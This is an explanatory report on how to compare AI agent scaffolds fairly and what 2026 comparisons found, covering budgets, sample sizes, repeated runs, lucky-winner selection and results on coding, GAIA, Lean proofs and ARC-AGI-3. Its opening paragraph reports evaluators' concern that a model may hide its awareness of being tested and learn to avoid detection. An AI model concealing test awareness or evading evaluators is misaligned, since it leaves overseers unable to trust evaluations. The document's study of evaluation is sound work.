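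Fewer visible signs of test awareness wouldn't show that a model is less aware of being tested. According to Forkast, Apollo, which tests models for deception, warned after testing GPT-5.6 Sol that such a drop could mean the awareness is "less visible to evaluators". METR was somewhat reassured that the same model's misbehaviour was fairly open, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. METR might be more worried if future models showed far fewer faults, since those models could have learned to avoid detection. It thinks evaluators could rule this out only with deep access to the developer's internal systems, which they don't get in an ordinary test before release.

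## Designing a fair comparison between scaffolds

One scaffold can outscore another because it works better, or because it had more money, time or help. An evaluator can try to hold eight things equal:

| What to hold equal | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Tokens | A count that leaves out subagents, critics or summaries favours scaffolds that use them |
| Dollars | Prices change, and discounts for stored input favour some designs |
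| Wall-clock time | A time limit favours parallel agents, and a slow server can use it up |
| Submissions | Each verdict gives the agent information, so a scaffold that submits more often learns more |
| Tools | Two command lines may have different time limits or installed programs |
| Information | A prompt may contain hints, or worked examples that resemble the test |
| Human help | Somebody may suggest an approach, restart a stuck run or pick the best answer |
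| Engineering effort | The evaluator may have tuned one scaffold for months and left the other on its default settings |

Small differences in tools are easy to miss. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) compares three scaffolds, one of which stops any command that runs longer than 30 seconds, while the other two set no limit. Those two also gave agents a different version of Node, which runs JavaScript, from the one the grader used. In 13 runs, the agent rebuilt a component with its version of Node and the grader then crashed. Extra information given to the agent can be just as hard to notice. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) cites a finding that one of the official scaffolds for τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, loads examples that overlap with the test problems.

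Engineering effort is the hardest factor to equalise. UK AISI points out that a pass rate doesn't show how much higher it would be with more engineering. The evaluator can at least record the hours spent on each scaffold and the number of versions tried.

### Tokens, dollars or hours

Scaffolds that use equal numbers of tokens usually differ in cost and time, so a comparison usually can't equalise all three. Two invented scaffolds that run the same model illustrate this. The "editor" is a single agent that rewrites its notes before every call. It needs few tokens, but its prompt changes each time, so the provider can't reuse any stored computation. The "team" is ten agents that work in parallel from the same long prompt, which the provider stores.

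At the Claude Fable 5.2 prices given earlier, the editor's tokens (94% new input, 6% output) cost about $10 per million, and the team's (98% stored input, 2% output) cost about $1 per million. The editor uses 2 million tokens an hour and the team uses 10 million.

| Limit per attempt | Editor | Team |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million tokens | 50% | 40% |
| $10 | 30% (1 million tokens) | 50% (10 million tokens) |
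| 1 hour | 38% (2 million tokens) | 50% (10 million tokens) |

The editor is 10 points ahead with equal tokens, 20 behind with equal money and 12 behind with equal time. All three comparisons are fair, so the evaluator should limit whichever resource is scarce for the people who will use the result, and record the other two so that readers can make those comparisons as well. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) similarly recommends choosing a model and harness together, by their pass rate within a token and time budget.

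Real scaffolds differ this much in resource use. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the model Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of investment-banking work, found that the scaffold had a modest effect on scores but a substantial one on running time and cost.

### One common scaffold, or the best one for each model

People who compare models disagree about which scaffold to use. One view is that every model should run in the same simple scaffold. If the tools, prompts and budget are also the same, the evaluator can attribute a difference in scores to the model. Nobody has to judge whether two engineering teams tried equally hard, and anyone can repeat the test. Comparing models in different scaffolds can easily mislead. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites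 six leading models that scored within 4.9 points of one another on SWE-bench Pro in a standard scaffold. Moving one of them to its developer's own scaffold raised its score by 9.5 points.

However, a common scaffold isn't necessarily neutral. The coding model DeepSWE-preview trained in a scaffold called R2E-Gym. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* reports that DeepSWE-preview scored 34.4% in R2E-Gym, almost the same as the 34.9% scored by Devstral-2, a much larger model. In a minimal scaffold that neither model had trained in, DeepSWE-preview scored 31.4% and Devstral-2 scored 63.5%. An evaluator who ran only one of these comparisons could not have known that the gap depended on the scaffold.

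The other view is that each model should have the best scaffold available for it. Attackers and people who badly need a problem solved will look for the scaffold that suits the model. METR's early guidelines (2024) call for "the best available scaffolding + tooling", including a command line and a way to manage tasks longer than the context window. METR expected AI companies to have much better agents than its own. A later survey, *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), finds that the scores developers report with their own scaffolds consistently exceed the best open-source results.

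A model's score with its best scaffold also depends on the engineers' skill and budget. The score is still only a lower bound on what the model can do, and outsiders can't repeat the test if the scaffold is secret.

A customer choosing between products needs only the best-scaffold scores, and a researcher studying whether a training method worked may need only the common-scaffold scores. A decision that depends on both the size of a gain and its cause requires both kinds of score. Suppose a new model, in a new scaffold, breaks into twice as many test networks as its predecessor. The best-scaffold score shows how dangerous the combination is. Testing both models in a common scaffold helps show whether the new model is responsible for the gain. If it isn't, the older model may have become more dangerous too, because anyone can put it in the new scaffold.

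Under either view, the grading should stay the same. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government evaluators, recommends scoring all models identically but allows different prompts and settings when the aim is to find out what each model can do.

### Crossing models with scaffolds

An evaluator with a large enough budget should run every model in every scaffold. Zhang and colleagues call this a factorial protocol, as opposed to a locked-harness protocol, which uses the same scaffold for every model. Starace used a factorial design on GAIA, with three scaffolds, five models and three attempts per question, and registered the predictions in advance.

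Here is a small invented example:

| | Plain scaffold | Elaborate scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 60% |
| Model B | 46% | 66% |

Model A leads by 4 points in the plain scaffold (50% to 46%), and Model B leads by 6 in the elaborate one (66% to 60%). The two models' averages are almost equal, at 55% and 56%, while the scaffolds' averages are 48% and 63%. Zhang and colleagues propose dividing the variance of the four scores into parts due to the model, the scaffold and their interaction, which arises when a scaffold helps one model more than the other. Here the scaffold accounts for 90% of the variance, the interaction for 10% and the model for 0.4%.

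These shares depend on which models and scaffolds the evaluator includes. Adding a very weak model would increase the model's share, and adding a broken scaffold would increase the scaffold's. A finding that scaffolds matter more than models therefore applies only to those compared. The individual scores are more useful because they show which model leads in each scaffold.

### Tuning on separate problems

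Before the comparison, evaluators usually adjust prompts, tools and settings. If they do this on the test problems, the tuned scaffold will score too high. The AI Security Institute has a structured protocol for elicitation experiments, a checklist that appeared on July 16, 2025 in AISI's *Science of Evaluations* series. An evaluator could work through the items in AISI's summary in this order:

1. Choose a baseline, such as a simple agent, for each change to beat.
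2. Decide how to analyse the results.
3. Run a small pilot study.
4. Keep the tuning problems separate from the test problems, and check whether the two sets differ in ways that would stop an improvement from carrying over.
5. Improve the agent. Fix its worst failures, confirm that it uses its tools properly, and try every prompting technique that could help, such as asking for step-by-step reasoning.
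6. Report negative as well as positive results in a standard format, so that colleagues don't repeat failed experiments.

AISI describes elicitation as part science and part craft, and treats the more intuitive advice on its list as evolving norms.

For the fourth step, NAAIMES refers evaluators to AISI's protocol and recommends a three-way split. Evaluators explore with two to five problems, tune on 70–80% of the collection, and keep the other 20–30% unseen until the final test, after tuning is finished. NAAIMES calls these percentages a rule of thumb. With a collection of 100 problems, the final test would have only 20 to 30, which is far too few to distinguish two good scaffolds. A comparison therefore needs a larger collection or a smaller share for tuning. Each scaffold should also get the same amount of tuning, such as the same number of versions tried.

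The evaluator should write down the budget and the stopping rule before the final test. Someone who had already seen the results for the editor and the team could make either one win by choosing the budget. Testing more problems until one scaffold is significantly ahead is also unfair, because each extra check is another chance for a scaffold to be ahead by luck.

### How many problems a 5-point gain needs

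Suppose scaffold A solves 65% of 200 problems and scaffold B solves 60%. Both solve 92 of the problems, neither solves 42, A alone solves 38, and B alone solves 28. Only the 66 problems that exactly one scaffold solves provide evidence about which is better. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends analysing results problem by problem in this way, instead of comparing two overall averages.

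The standard error of the difference is √((d − δ²)/N), where d is the share of problems that only one scaffold solves, δ is the difference in success rates and N is the number of problems. Here that is √((0.33 − 0.0025)/200), or 4.0 points. The 95% interval therefore runs from A being 3 points worse to A being 13 points better, so it's still unclear which scaffold is better.

To plan a test that has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ at the usual 5% significance level, the evaluator needs

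N = 7.85 × (d − δ²) / δ²

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, calculates that detecting the difference between success rates of 65% and 60% takes 1,028 problems when both scaffolds attempt the same problems and their results have a correlation of 0.30. If the scaffolds agreed more often, with different results on only 10% of the problems, about 306 would be enough. Testing the scaffolds on different problems would require about 1,470 for each. Kotawala also warns that three common calculators and formulas for unpaired tests give about half the right number if the user multiplies their output by one minus the correlation.

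At $50 per attempt, running both scaffolds on 1,028 problems would cost about $103,000. The number of problems required is inversely proportional to the square of the difference between the scaffolds, so detecting a 10-point gain takes about a quarter as many.

Many studies are much smaller. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) explains that a standard paired test can't reach the usual 5% cutoff unless one scaffold solves at least six problems that the other doesn't. Six is enough only if the other scaffold solves none that the first one misses. If the scaffolds were equally good, six problems solved by only one of them would all favour the same scaffold 3% of the time, and five would 6% of the time. On 60 problems, six is a 10-point difference, so an observed gain of 5 points can never pass the test.

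Even a large test may be too small to separate closely ranked models. MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test, has 12,032 questions, but Kotawala found that 4 of the 9 gaps between neighbouring models in its top ten were too small to resolve to this standard. The number rose to 6 after allowing for dependence between questions on the same subject.

### Repeating the runs

An agent can solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* reran an unchanged configuration on the same 15 tasks, and the success rate went from 73.3% to 86.7%, a difference of two tasks. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* ran each of its configurations ten times on 500 software issues, and the highest and lowest scores for a configuration were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. Some configurations had a standard deviation of more than 1.5 points even with the model's temperature set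 to zero, which is supposed to remove randomness from its output.

With a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, the scores from single runs of two equally good scaffolds will differ by chance by up to 4.2 points 95% of the time. Averaging ten runs of each reduces that to 1.3 points. Ten runs each are enough to compare the scaffolds on those 500 issues, but a claim about other issues also has to account for how much the results depend on which problems were chosen.

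If each scaffold makes r attempts at each of N problems, the variance of the average difference is

(B + W/r) / N

B measures how much the true difference varies from one problem to another, and W is the variance that luck adds to a single pair of attempts. Doubling r and halving N keeps the number of attempts and the variance due to luck the same, but doubles the variance due to the choice of problems. New problems are therefore a better use of attempts than repeats, but open problems with reliable checkers are scarce, so repeats may be the only choice. In that case, the evaluator should average the attempts at each problem before calculating the interval, because ten attempts at one problem provide less information than one attempt at each of ten problems.

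Repeats are especially expensive when the scaffold itself keeps changing. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) followed 27 independent chains of revisions on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of games. The gains varied so much between chains that a study of this size could reliably detect an average gain only if it was about 6.5 points or more. By the formula above, detecting a 5-point gain would take about 45 chains. Testing every version ten times instead of once would have added about $145,000 to the cost.

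### Selection of a lucky winner

Someone who tries many versions of a scaffold and reports the best score will usually overstate how good that version is. Suppose 16 versions would all solve 50% of problems in the long run, and each attempts 100 problems. Each measured score then has a standard deviation of 5 points. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives the average lead of the best of 16 independent scores as 1.77 standard deviations. The best version would then score about 59%, an apparent gain of 9 points due only to luck. Versions of one scaffold tend to solve the same problems, which makes the apparent gain smaller. With a correlation of 0.5 between their results, it would be about 6 points.

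If the versions' true success rates differ, part of the winner's measured lead is real. With independent errors, the real fraction is on average s²/(s² + e²), where s is the standard deviation of the true success rates and e is that of the measurement errors. If s is 2 points and e is 5, the best-scoring of 16 versions leads the average by 9.5 points, but only 1.3 of those are real.

Hu and Tang tested this in loops where small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions and kept any version that scored better. When the loop chose versions using the same 16 problems throughout, its final score was 13 to 20 points above its accuracy on 600 separate problems. With 256 problems, the excess was 1 to 5 points. Stricter rules for accepting a new version did not beat the keep-if-better rule over whole runs. Testing the first and last versions on 64 unused problems removed the bias on average, though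 single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

Leaderboards have the same problem, because many teams submit and readers look at the top. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, studied 173 combinations of model and scaffold on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They repeatedly drew smaller random samples of the tasks, ranked the entries again, and measured how far each sample's winner scored above its own result on all 500. After scaling for the sample size, they lowered the two leaders' scores from 79.2% to 78.3%. This 0.9-point correction is about the size of the median improvement that took first place in 2025, which was 0.8 points. The test can't reliably rank the 13 entries in the top group.

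### Searching for a scaffold automatically

Programs that search for better scaffolds make this kind of selection many times over. In an October 2026 paper, *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026), one model proposed 80 versions of a scaffold and a smaller model ran inside each. Testing every version on all 300 search problems would take 24,000 evaluations. The researchers asked how many of these the search needs, and how many should go to choosing the final version. Their method, EvalAlloc, works like this:

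1. It tests the first ten versions on all 300 problems and finds the most informative ones, which some versions solve and others don't.
2. It tests each later version on only 60 problems. Of these, 54 are the same for every version, which makes comparisons less noisy.
3. A statistical model predicts each version's results on the other 240, so that the search can compare all the versions on one scale.
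4. After the search, it tests the versions on growing sets of 30, 60, 120 and 300 problems, and keeps the best 30, 15, 8 and finally 1. It reuses earlier results where it can.

Luo and colleagues then scored the chosen scaffold on separate test problems, so the lucky-winner effect didn't inflate the reported scores. They used two search programs, ShinkaEvolve and AdaEvolve, on four benchmarks of question answering, fact checking and instruction following. The table gives the average test scores out of 100, with the share of the full number of evaluations in brackets.

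| How the search used evaluations | ShinkaEvolve | AdaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| None, and kept the last version | 50.4 (0%) | 59.1 (0%) |
| Only to choose the final version | 67.8 (22%) | 64.0 (23%) |
| A random half of the problems for each version | 69.1 (42%) | 68.9 (49%) |
| A fifth of the problems, then all for promising versions | 69.5 (47%) | 70.1 (56%) |
| All problems for every version | 69.7 (84%) | 70.9 (99%) |
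| EvalAlloc | 70.8 (44%) | 72.3 (46%) |

In tests with ShinkaEvolve, skipping the final round of selection lowered EvalAlloc's score by 1.7 points, and choosing the shared problems at random lowered it by 2.9. These differences are uncertain because each result is an average of only three runs. On the fact-checking benchmark, EvalAlloc's scores with ShinkaEvolve had a standard deviation of 8.5 points. The study is good evidence that EvalAlloc can produce an equally good scaffold with about half the evaluations, but weak evidence that it finds a better one. The tasks were also short, and a 60-problem sample would take far more compute if each attempt lasted hours.

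The saving also depends on whether it is measured in evaluations or tokens. With ShinkaEvolve, EvalAlloc used 52% as many evaluations as full testing but 65% as many tokens. This is partly because better scaffolds and the informative problems tended to use more tokens.

A fair comparison has to count the cost of the search that produced the new scaffold. Suppose the search costs $20,000 and the evaluator then runs the new scaffold once on each of 100 problems, at $20 per attempt. The $22,000 total would have paid for 11 attempts per problem with the old scaffold at the same price. If a checker can recognise a correct answer, the new scaffold should have to beat the old one's pass@11. For a company that will use the new scaffold for 100,000 attempts, the search adds only 20 cents to each, so comparing single attempts is reasonable.

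## What comparisons of scaffolds have found

Some comparisons of scaffolds on the same model published in 2026 found no clear difference, while in others the better scaffold more than tripled the score. The studies used different kinds of task, different budgets and scaffolds of very different quality, so their results conflict less than they seem to.

### Commercial coding agents against plain scaffolds

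In February 2026, METR tested whether it underestimates models by running them in its own scaffolds instead of the products that developers have tuned for them. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in a simple ReAct loop, and GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe. In Triframe, an advisor suggests a strategy before every action, several copies of the model propose actions, and other copies rate the proposals. Each model had the same tasks and token budget in both scaffolds, with 8 million tokens for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5.

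Neither Claude Code nor Codex produced a significantly longer time horizon than the scaffold it was compared with. METR resampled its results many times and compared the horizons in each sample. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, so the two were about even. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so Triframe may have been slightly better.

This test could still have missed a sizeable difference, because time horizons are imprecise. METR's first estimate for Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) later recalculated the horizons of many models on a larger set of tasks, and the new estimates generally fell within the old intervals. Running both scaffolds on the same tasks cancels only some of this uncertainty.

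Two checks make the result more convincing. Claude Code's success rate was still rising at 8 million tokens, so METR repeated that test with 32 million, and the horizon barely changed. METR also looked for technical faults on tasks where the products did much worse than its own scaffolds, and gave credit for some correct answers that its scoring code had rejected because of stray spaces or line breaks. Checking only those tasks favoured the products, but they still didn't outperform METR's scaffolds.

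The products may have done no better because their makers designed them for people who check in on the work. In Codex, GPT-5 ended many runs by offering further help, though there was no user to reply. In one Claude Code run, Opus 4.5 reached the last step of a four-step plan, found that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. A commenter on *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* describes a general consensus that GPT models do better in Codex than elsewhere. That could be true of interactive work but not of METR's tasks. METR also notes that GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 made for Codex, might have done better there, but doubts that it would have more than doubled the horizon.

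### Office-style questions

Starace found much larger differences on GAIA when comparing ReAct with two structured scaffolds, Planner-Actor-Rater and planner-then-executor. Planner-Actor-Rater divides the work between a planner, an actor that uses the tools and a rater that reviews progress and can ask for revisions. In planner-then-executor, the model writes the whole plan before it uses any tools. The study used 53 easier questions (Level 1) and 86 harder ones (Level 2), and GAIA's official scorer marked the answers.

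An error in a web-fetching tool interrupted about a fifth of Claude Opus 4.7's Level 2 runs in the structured scaffolds, and some runs by the other Claude models. The first results column counts these runs as failures, and the other two exclude them. All figures are percentage points on Level 2.

| Model | Best scaffold over worst, interrupted runs counted as failures | Best scaffold over worst, interrupted runs left out | Planner-Actor-Rater over ReAct, interrupted runs left out |
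|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 26 | 19.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 22 | 22.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | 28 | 27.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17 | 17 | 5.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 | 6 | 1.6 |

Planner-Actor-Rater clearly helped the three Claude models, but the 95% intervals for its effect on Gemini and GPT-5.5 include zero. Starace concludes that the benefit of this structure depends on a model's family, not on its capability. Gemini did benefit from planning first. With its best scaffold, planner-then-executor, it reached 86% on Level 2 at $0.23 per correct answer, the highest accuracy and lowest cost of any combination of model and scaffold.

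The 28-point gap for Opus probably overstates the effect of structure. The omitted runs were ones in which a web fetch failed, so they may have involved harder questions than the rest. ReAct also had a web browser, while the two structured scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. Those two scaffolds helped Opus about equally, so their shared tools could account for part of the gain. Starace also switched off the models' reasoning mode to save money, and a separate planning step may help a model more if it can't plan privately before it acts.

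Starace predicted that the planner-then-executor scaffold would do best on questions that come with a document. Of ten comparisons (five models on two levels), one supported this, four contradicted it and five were inconclusive. The supporting result disappeared when Starace left out the interrupted runs. The test was weak because only 16 questions had such documents. Gemini and GPT-5.5 already answered all the Level 2 questions with documents correctly in ReAct, so planning couldn't have improved their scores on those.

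### The hundredfold claim

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues report a far larger figure, with a model's efficiency on a benchmark varying 100-fold between scaffolds "in some cases". They used the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records the accuracy and cost of 18 models on a range of benchmarks. It typically runs each model both in a scaffold made for the benchmark and in a general-purpose one. They estimate that the price of a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold a year, so a 100-fold saving would equal about two years of progress.

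The data support the claim that some scaffolds are very wasteful, but not that a typical choice of scaffold changes the cost 100-fold. The 100-fold figure comes from the largest gaps between curves that show the best accuracy available at each cost. Each curve combines several models, so the two points compared may belong to different models. The baseline is a single general-purpose scaffold that makes the model write Python code for every action, even a web search. Gundlach and colleagues say that a weaker baseline would have made the other scaffolds look even better, and that the specialised ones may be overfitted to their benchmarks.

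Their average results are less dramatic. Most specialised scaffolds raised accuracy, but some did so only by using many more tokens. On GAIA, the specialised scaffold helped some models and hurt others. On ScienceAgentBench, a test of scientific programming, every model cost less to run and was more accurate with the specialised scaffold.

Gundlach and colleagues also report that scaffolds explain more of the variation in their data than models do. A regression on cost and benchmark explained about 52% of the variation, and adding scaffolds to it improved the fit more than adding models did. However, a model's price partly reflects how good it is, so controlling for cost may hide some of the models' contribution.

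Where researchers have compared one model in two scaffolds at similar accuracy, costs have differed much less. Moalla and colleagues report that Humanfia, another simple loop for Lean, cost five times as much as h1 to solve the same number of Putnam problems (670) with GPT-5.5. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Kimi K3's token use per solved task differed by a factor of two between scaffolds.

### Formal proofs

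Lean proofs provide the best test of elaborate workflows, because the checker is reliable and several studies report costs in dollars. Tsoukalas and colleagues' full AlphaProof Nexus agent resolved nine of 353 open Erdős statements. A basic agent that alternates between writing a proof and checking it in Lean later solved the same nine. Both agents used Gemini 3.1 Pro to write the proofs.

To compare costs, the researchers gave the full agent ten attempts per problem with ten subagents each, and the basic agent 100 attempts with one subagent each. They grouped the basic agent's attempts to simulate several agents working in parallel. On problems 125 and 138, the full agent cost between a fifth and a half as much per success as the basic agent. On the other four problems discussed individually, it cost roughly twice as much per success. The full agent's costs exclude AlphaProof, which cost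 about $60 per problem, but including it doesn't change which agent cost less per success.

This comparison favours the full agent in one respect, because it covers only the nine problems that agent had already solved. The basic agent could at best match it. The researchers didn't run the basic agent on the other 344 problems, some of which it might have solved. The costs also leave out groups of attempts that produced no proof.

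AlphaProof alone solved none of the nine problems. The basic agent, a simple loop, also solved none when it used smaller Gemini models, so it needed a strong model. Tsoukalas and colleagues say that when they were planning the study, such loops had done poorly on competition problems.

Moalla and colleagues tested their own simple loop, h1, on the six problems that Tsoukalas and colleagues had analysed individually, also with Gemini 3.1 Pro. On five of them, a single long h1 attempt succeeded 82.5% of the time at an average cost of $121 per success, compared with 76% and $317 for the full AlphaProof Nexus agent. These averages exclude the sixth problem, number 125, because h1 never solved it. All 16 of its attempts ended with Lean timing out, so the full agent kept its advantage on the problem where it had been most useful.

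On larger sets of problems, h1 usually matched or beat elaborate workflows that used the same model. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, h1 solved 598 of 672 Putnam problems with one attempt per problem, at about $1.08 each. Goedel-Architect, which plans a network of lemmas and assigns them to separate agents, solved 597 with four attempts per problem, at about $1.47 each. MerLean, another structured system, was an exception. With Opus 4.7 and no time limit, it solved ten of 23 graduate-level theorems while h1 solved nine, but it cost $118 per success compared with $44 for h1.

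A simple loop can still perform much worse than another scaffold. Moalla and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Flash on 100 Putnam problems with a cap of $20 per problem. The model solved 18 with AxProverBase, a loop that rewrites the whole proof after each round of feedback, and 69 with h1, which lets the model make small edits. In AxProverBase, 42% of the failed compilations stopped at an invalid library import, which h1 prevents by importing the whole library in advance.

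Claude Opus 4.8 solved 63 of 100 hard algebra problems in standard Claude Code, 73 when Claude Code had h1's prompt and Lean tools, and 83 in h1 itself. Changing only how often h1 summarised its work can also make a large difference. Gemini 3 Flash solved 50 Putnam problems when h1 summarised after every turn, 72 with ten turns between summaries, and 60 with 200. Moalla and colleagues designed h1 and ran the rival loops themselves, so they may have set up h1 more carefully. But the import errors and the effect of the summary setting show that design differences contributed.

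Adamczewski reports an even larger lead for a simple agent on OEIS Open. With a $50 cap, Claude Opus 4.8 in the plain loop resolved 147 of 492 conjectures about integer sequences (30%), while AlphaProof Nexus had resolved 44 (9%) at a similar cost per success. But the two agents also used different models, and Opus 4.8 was released about three months after the Gemini model in AlphaProof Nexus, so the result doesn't show how much of the lead came from the simpler scaffold.

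The comparisons within OEIS Open held the model constant. On a random subset of 100 conjectures, with a cap of $200 each, neither the scaffold with subagents nor an archive of 476,000 mathematics papers improved accuracy. The archive may have contained little useful material. It stops in 2022, and for 47% of the conjectures in the full set, the encyclopedia's entry for the sequence lists no links or references. A sample of 100 could also miss a gain of five points. Adamczewski didn't test either addition with the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which might have made better use of the subagents or the archive.

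### Unfamiliar games

The clearest gains from changing a scaffold come from games whose rules the agent has to discover. In ARC-AGI-3, the agent explores small puzzle games without instructions, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with a person. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why GPT-5.6 Sol did badly in the benchmark's official scaffold. The scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again. It also dropped the oldest messages once the transcript passed 175,000 characters.

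OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with summaries. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in a higher score, but extra compute is unlikely to have caused the gain, since the model used fewer tokens. The new scaffold stops the model from losing its earlier work, without adding an elaborate workflow.

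ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now includes both approaches. Its Standard scaffold carries forward notes that the model selects, and its Provider Adapter scaffold preserves reasoning and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists many other scaffolds for the game benchmark, but it doesn't hold the model constant, so its scores can't show what the scaffolds contribute.

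Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, asked whether an agent should spend its time improving its solution or its scaffold. They used five games from EdgeBench and gave each run 12 hours. In one condition, the agent refined its solution in a fixed scaffold. In the other, the scaffold could also be revised after every three submissions or two hours, whichever came first. Opus 4.8 started in Claude Code and GPT-5.4 in Codex. The table gives the average of the best scores from two runs.

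| Game | Opus 4.8, refining the solution | Opus 4.8, editing the scaffold | GPT-5.4, refining the solution | GPT-5.4, editing the scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dungeon Crawl Stone Soup | 17.1 | 22.4 | 9.9 | 13.3 |
| NetHack | 44.3 | 61.3 | 50.4 | 49.0 |
| OpenRCT2 (theme parks) | 38.4 | 47.8 | 36.2 | 50.0 |
| Battle for Wesnoth (tactics) | 88.0 | 86.0 | 81.5 | 86.0 |
| OpenTTD (transport) | 53.5 | 56.2 | 51.6 | 50.5 |
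| Average | 48.3 | 54.7 | 45.9 | 49.8 |

Editing the scaffold raised the average for both models, but more than half of the gain came from NetHack for Opus 4.8 and from OpenRCT2 for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 got slightly worse at NetHack. Each score came from only two runs, so differences of two or three points could easily be luck. The conditions had equal time but not necessarily equal tokens. Most of the edits changed the agent's memory, so the benefit may have come largely from regular reviews of what had gone wrong.

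The evidence from ARC-AGI-3 is stronger because it covers 25 games. Wang and colleagues allowed 2,000 actions per game and started from VISTA, a scaffold designed for these games, with its memory updates turned off. When the agent could revise its memory, tools and instructions during play, Opus 4.8's average score rose from 43.3 to 77.5, with gains on 19 games and losses on four. GPT-5.6 Terra's rose from 21.1 to 38.2, with gains on 18 and losses on six. Revising only the memory produced about half of the gain for Opus and less than a third for Terra. The agents' own tools, such as one that compares successive frames, contributed to the rest. Because the limit on actions doesn't limit thinking, part of the improvement may come from extra tokens.

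Wang and colleagues found that editing the scaffold solved fewer of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 than repeatedly refining the solution. They gave every method five rounds and access to the tests, and averaged the results over three models. Refining the solution solved 87.1% of the tasks, editing the scaffold separately for each task solved 85.6%, five independent attempts solved 82.0%, and developing one shared scaffold for all the tasks solved 79.0%. When they developed a shared scaffold on some tasks and tested it on 34 others, it averaged 63.2%, the same as the original scaffold.

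Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, found a similar contrast with a much smaller change. Rodionov altered one instruction to a Codex-based agent, encouraging it to stop and report when it was in difficulty. A script then resumed the conversation with a reminder of the goal but no advice about the task. With GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each at two levels of reasoning effort, the average ARC-AGI-3 score rose by 1.4 to 7.3 points. On Terminal-Bench, some scores rose slightly and others fell slightly.

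A scaffold written specifically for ARC-AGI-3 did better than the general agent, even with GPT-5.6 Sol. It organised the model's records and controlled when the model restarted a game, but gave it no extra rules or solutions. When a script handled the general agent's restarts, the gap narrowed by about 34% to 60%, although the agent already had the information it needed to restart correctly. The better scores cost more, and Rodionov doesn't separate the effect of better control from that of extra computation.

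### Are scaffolds losing importance?

Some of these researchers expect scaffolds to matter less as models improve. Moalla and colleagues and Adamczewski appeal to the "bitter lesson", Richard Sutton's argument that general methods that make use of more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of a problem. On this view, a better model will plan, split up problems and consult critics without a workflow that specifies when to do so. Tsoukalas and colleagues likewise think their full agent's remaining advantage may shrink.

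Gundlach and colleagues expect scaffolds to remain important or become more so, though they present this as a personal view. They also speculate that a company could gain an advantage by training its model inside its own scaffold and adapting each to the other. Rodionov concludes only that supplied procedures still matter for the models tested.

The two sides are partly discussing different features of scaffolds. The proof studies show that prescribed workflows have lost much of their advantage, but not that tools, memory and stopping rules have. Moalla and colleagues' own comparisons between simple loops produced some of the largest differences in this literature. A strong model may be able to plan its own proof, but it can't recover reasoning that the scaffold has deleted or look up a lemma without a search tool.

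There is much less evidence about whether the gap between scaffolds narrows as models improve. Measuring this would require running the same scaffolds with successive models. Moalla and colleagues report that h1 overtook MerLean when they replaced Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8, solving 13 theorems to MerLean's ten. But MerLean was still using the older model, and they acknowledge that it would probably improve with the newer one too. The result shows that a better model can outweigh a better workflow, but the workflow may still help.

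Starace's comparison of three Claude models is closer to a proper test, though the models differ more in size and price than in generation. Excluding interrupted runs, the gap between the best and worst scaffold on the easier questions fell from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. In Wang and colleagues' ARC-AGI-3 test, the revisable scaffold raised the scores of a stronger and a weaker model by almost the same proportion, about 80%. Neither result suggests that scaffolds stop mattering for strong models on hard tasks.

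A gap can also narrow because models already solve nearly every problem in the benchmark, which leaves little room for any scaffold to do better. VISTA's developers report perfect scores on all 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games with Claude Opus 5.0, so no other scaffold can score higher on those games with that model. Costs can still differ, as they did between h1 and Humanfia, which both solved 670 of 672 Putnam problems.

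Differences in feedback explain much of the remaining disagreement. Lean identifies exactly which step failed, and in command-line tasks the agent can run its program, so a capable model can correct its mistakes without a planner or a rater. GAIA has no such check during an attempt, which may be why a rater helped some models there. An unfamiliar game provides plenty of feedback, but it is useful only if the agent remembers it and draws the right conclusions, so memory and regular reviews help more.

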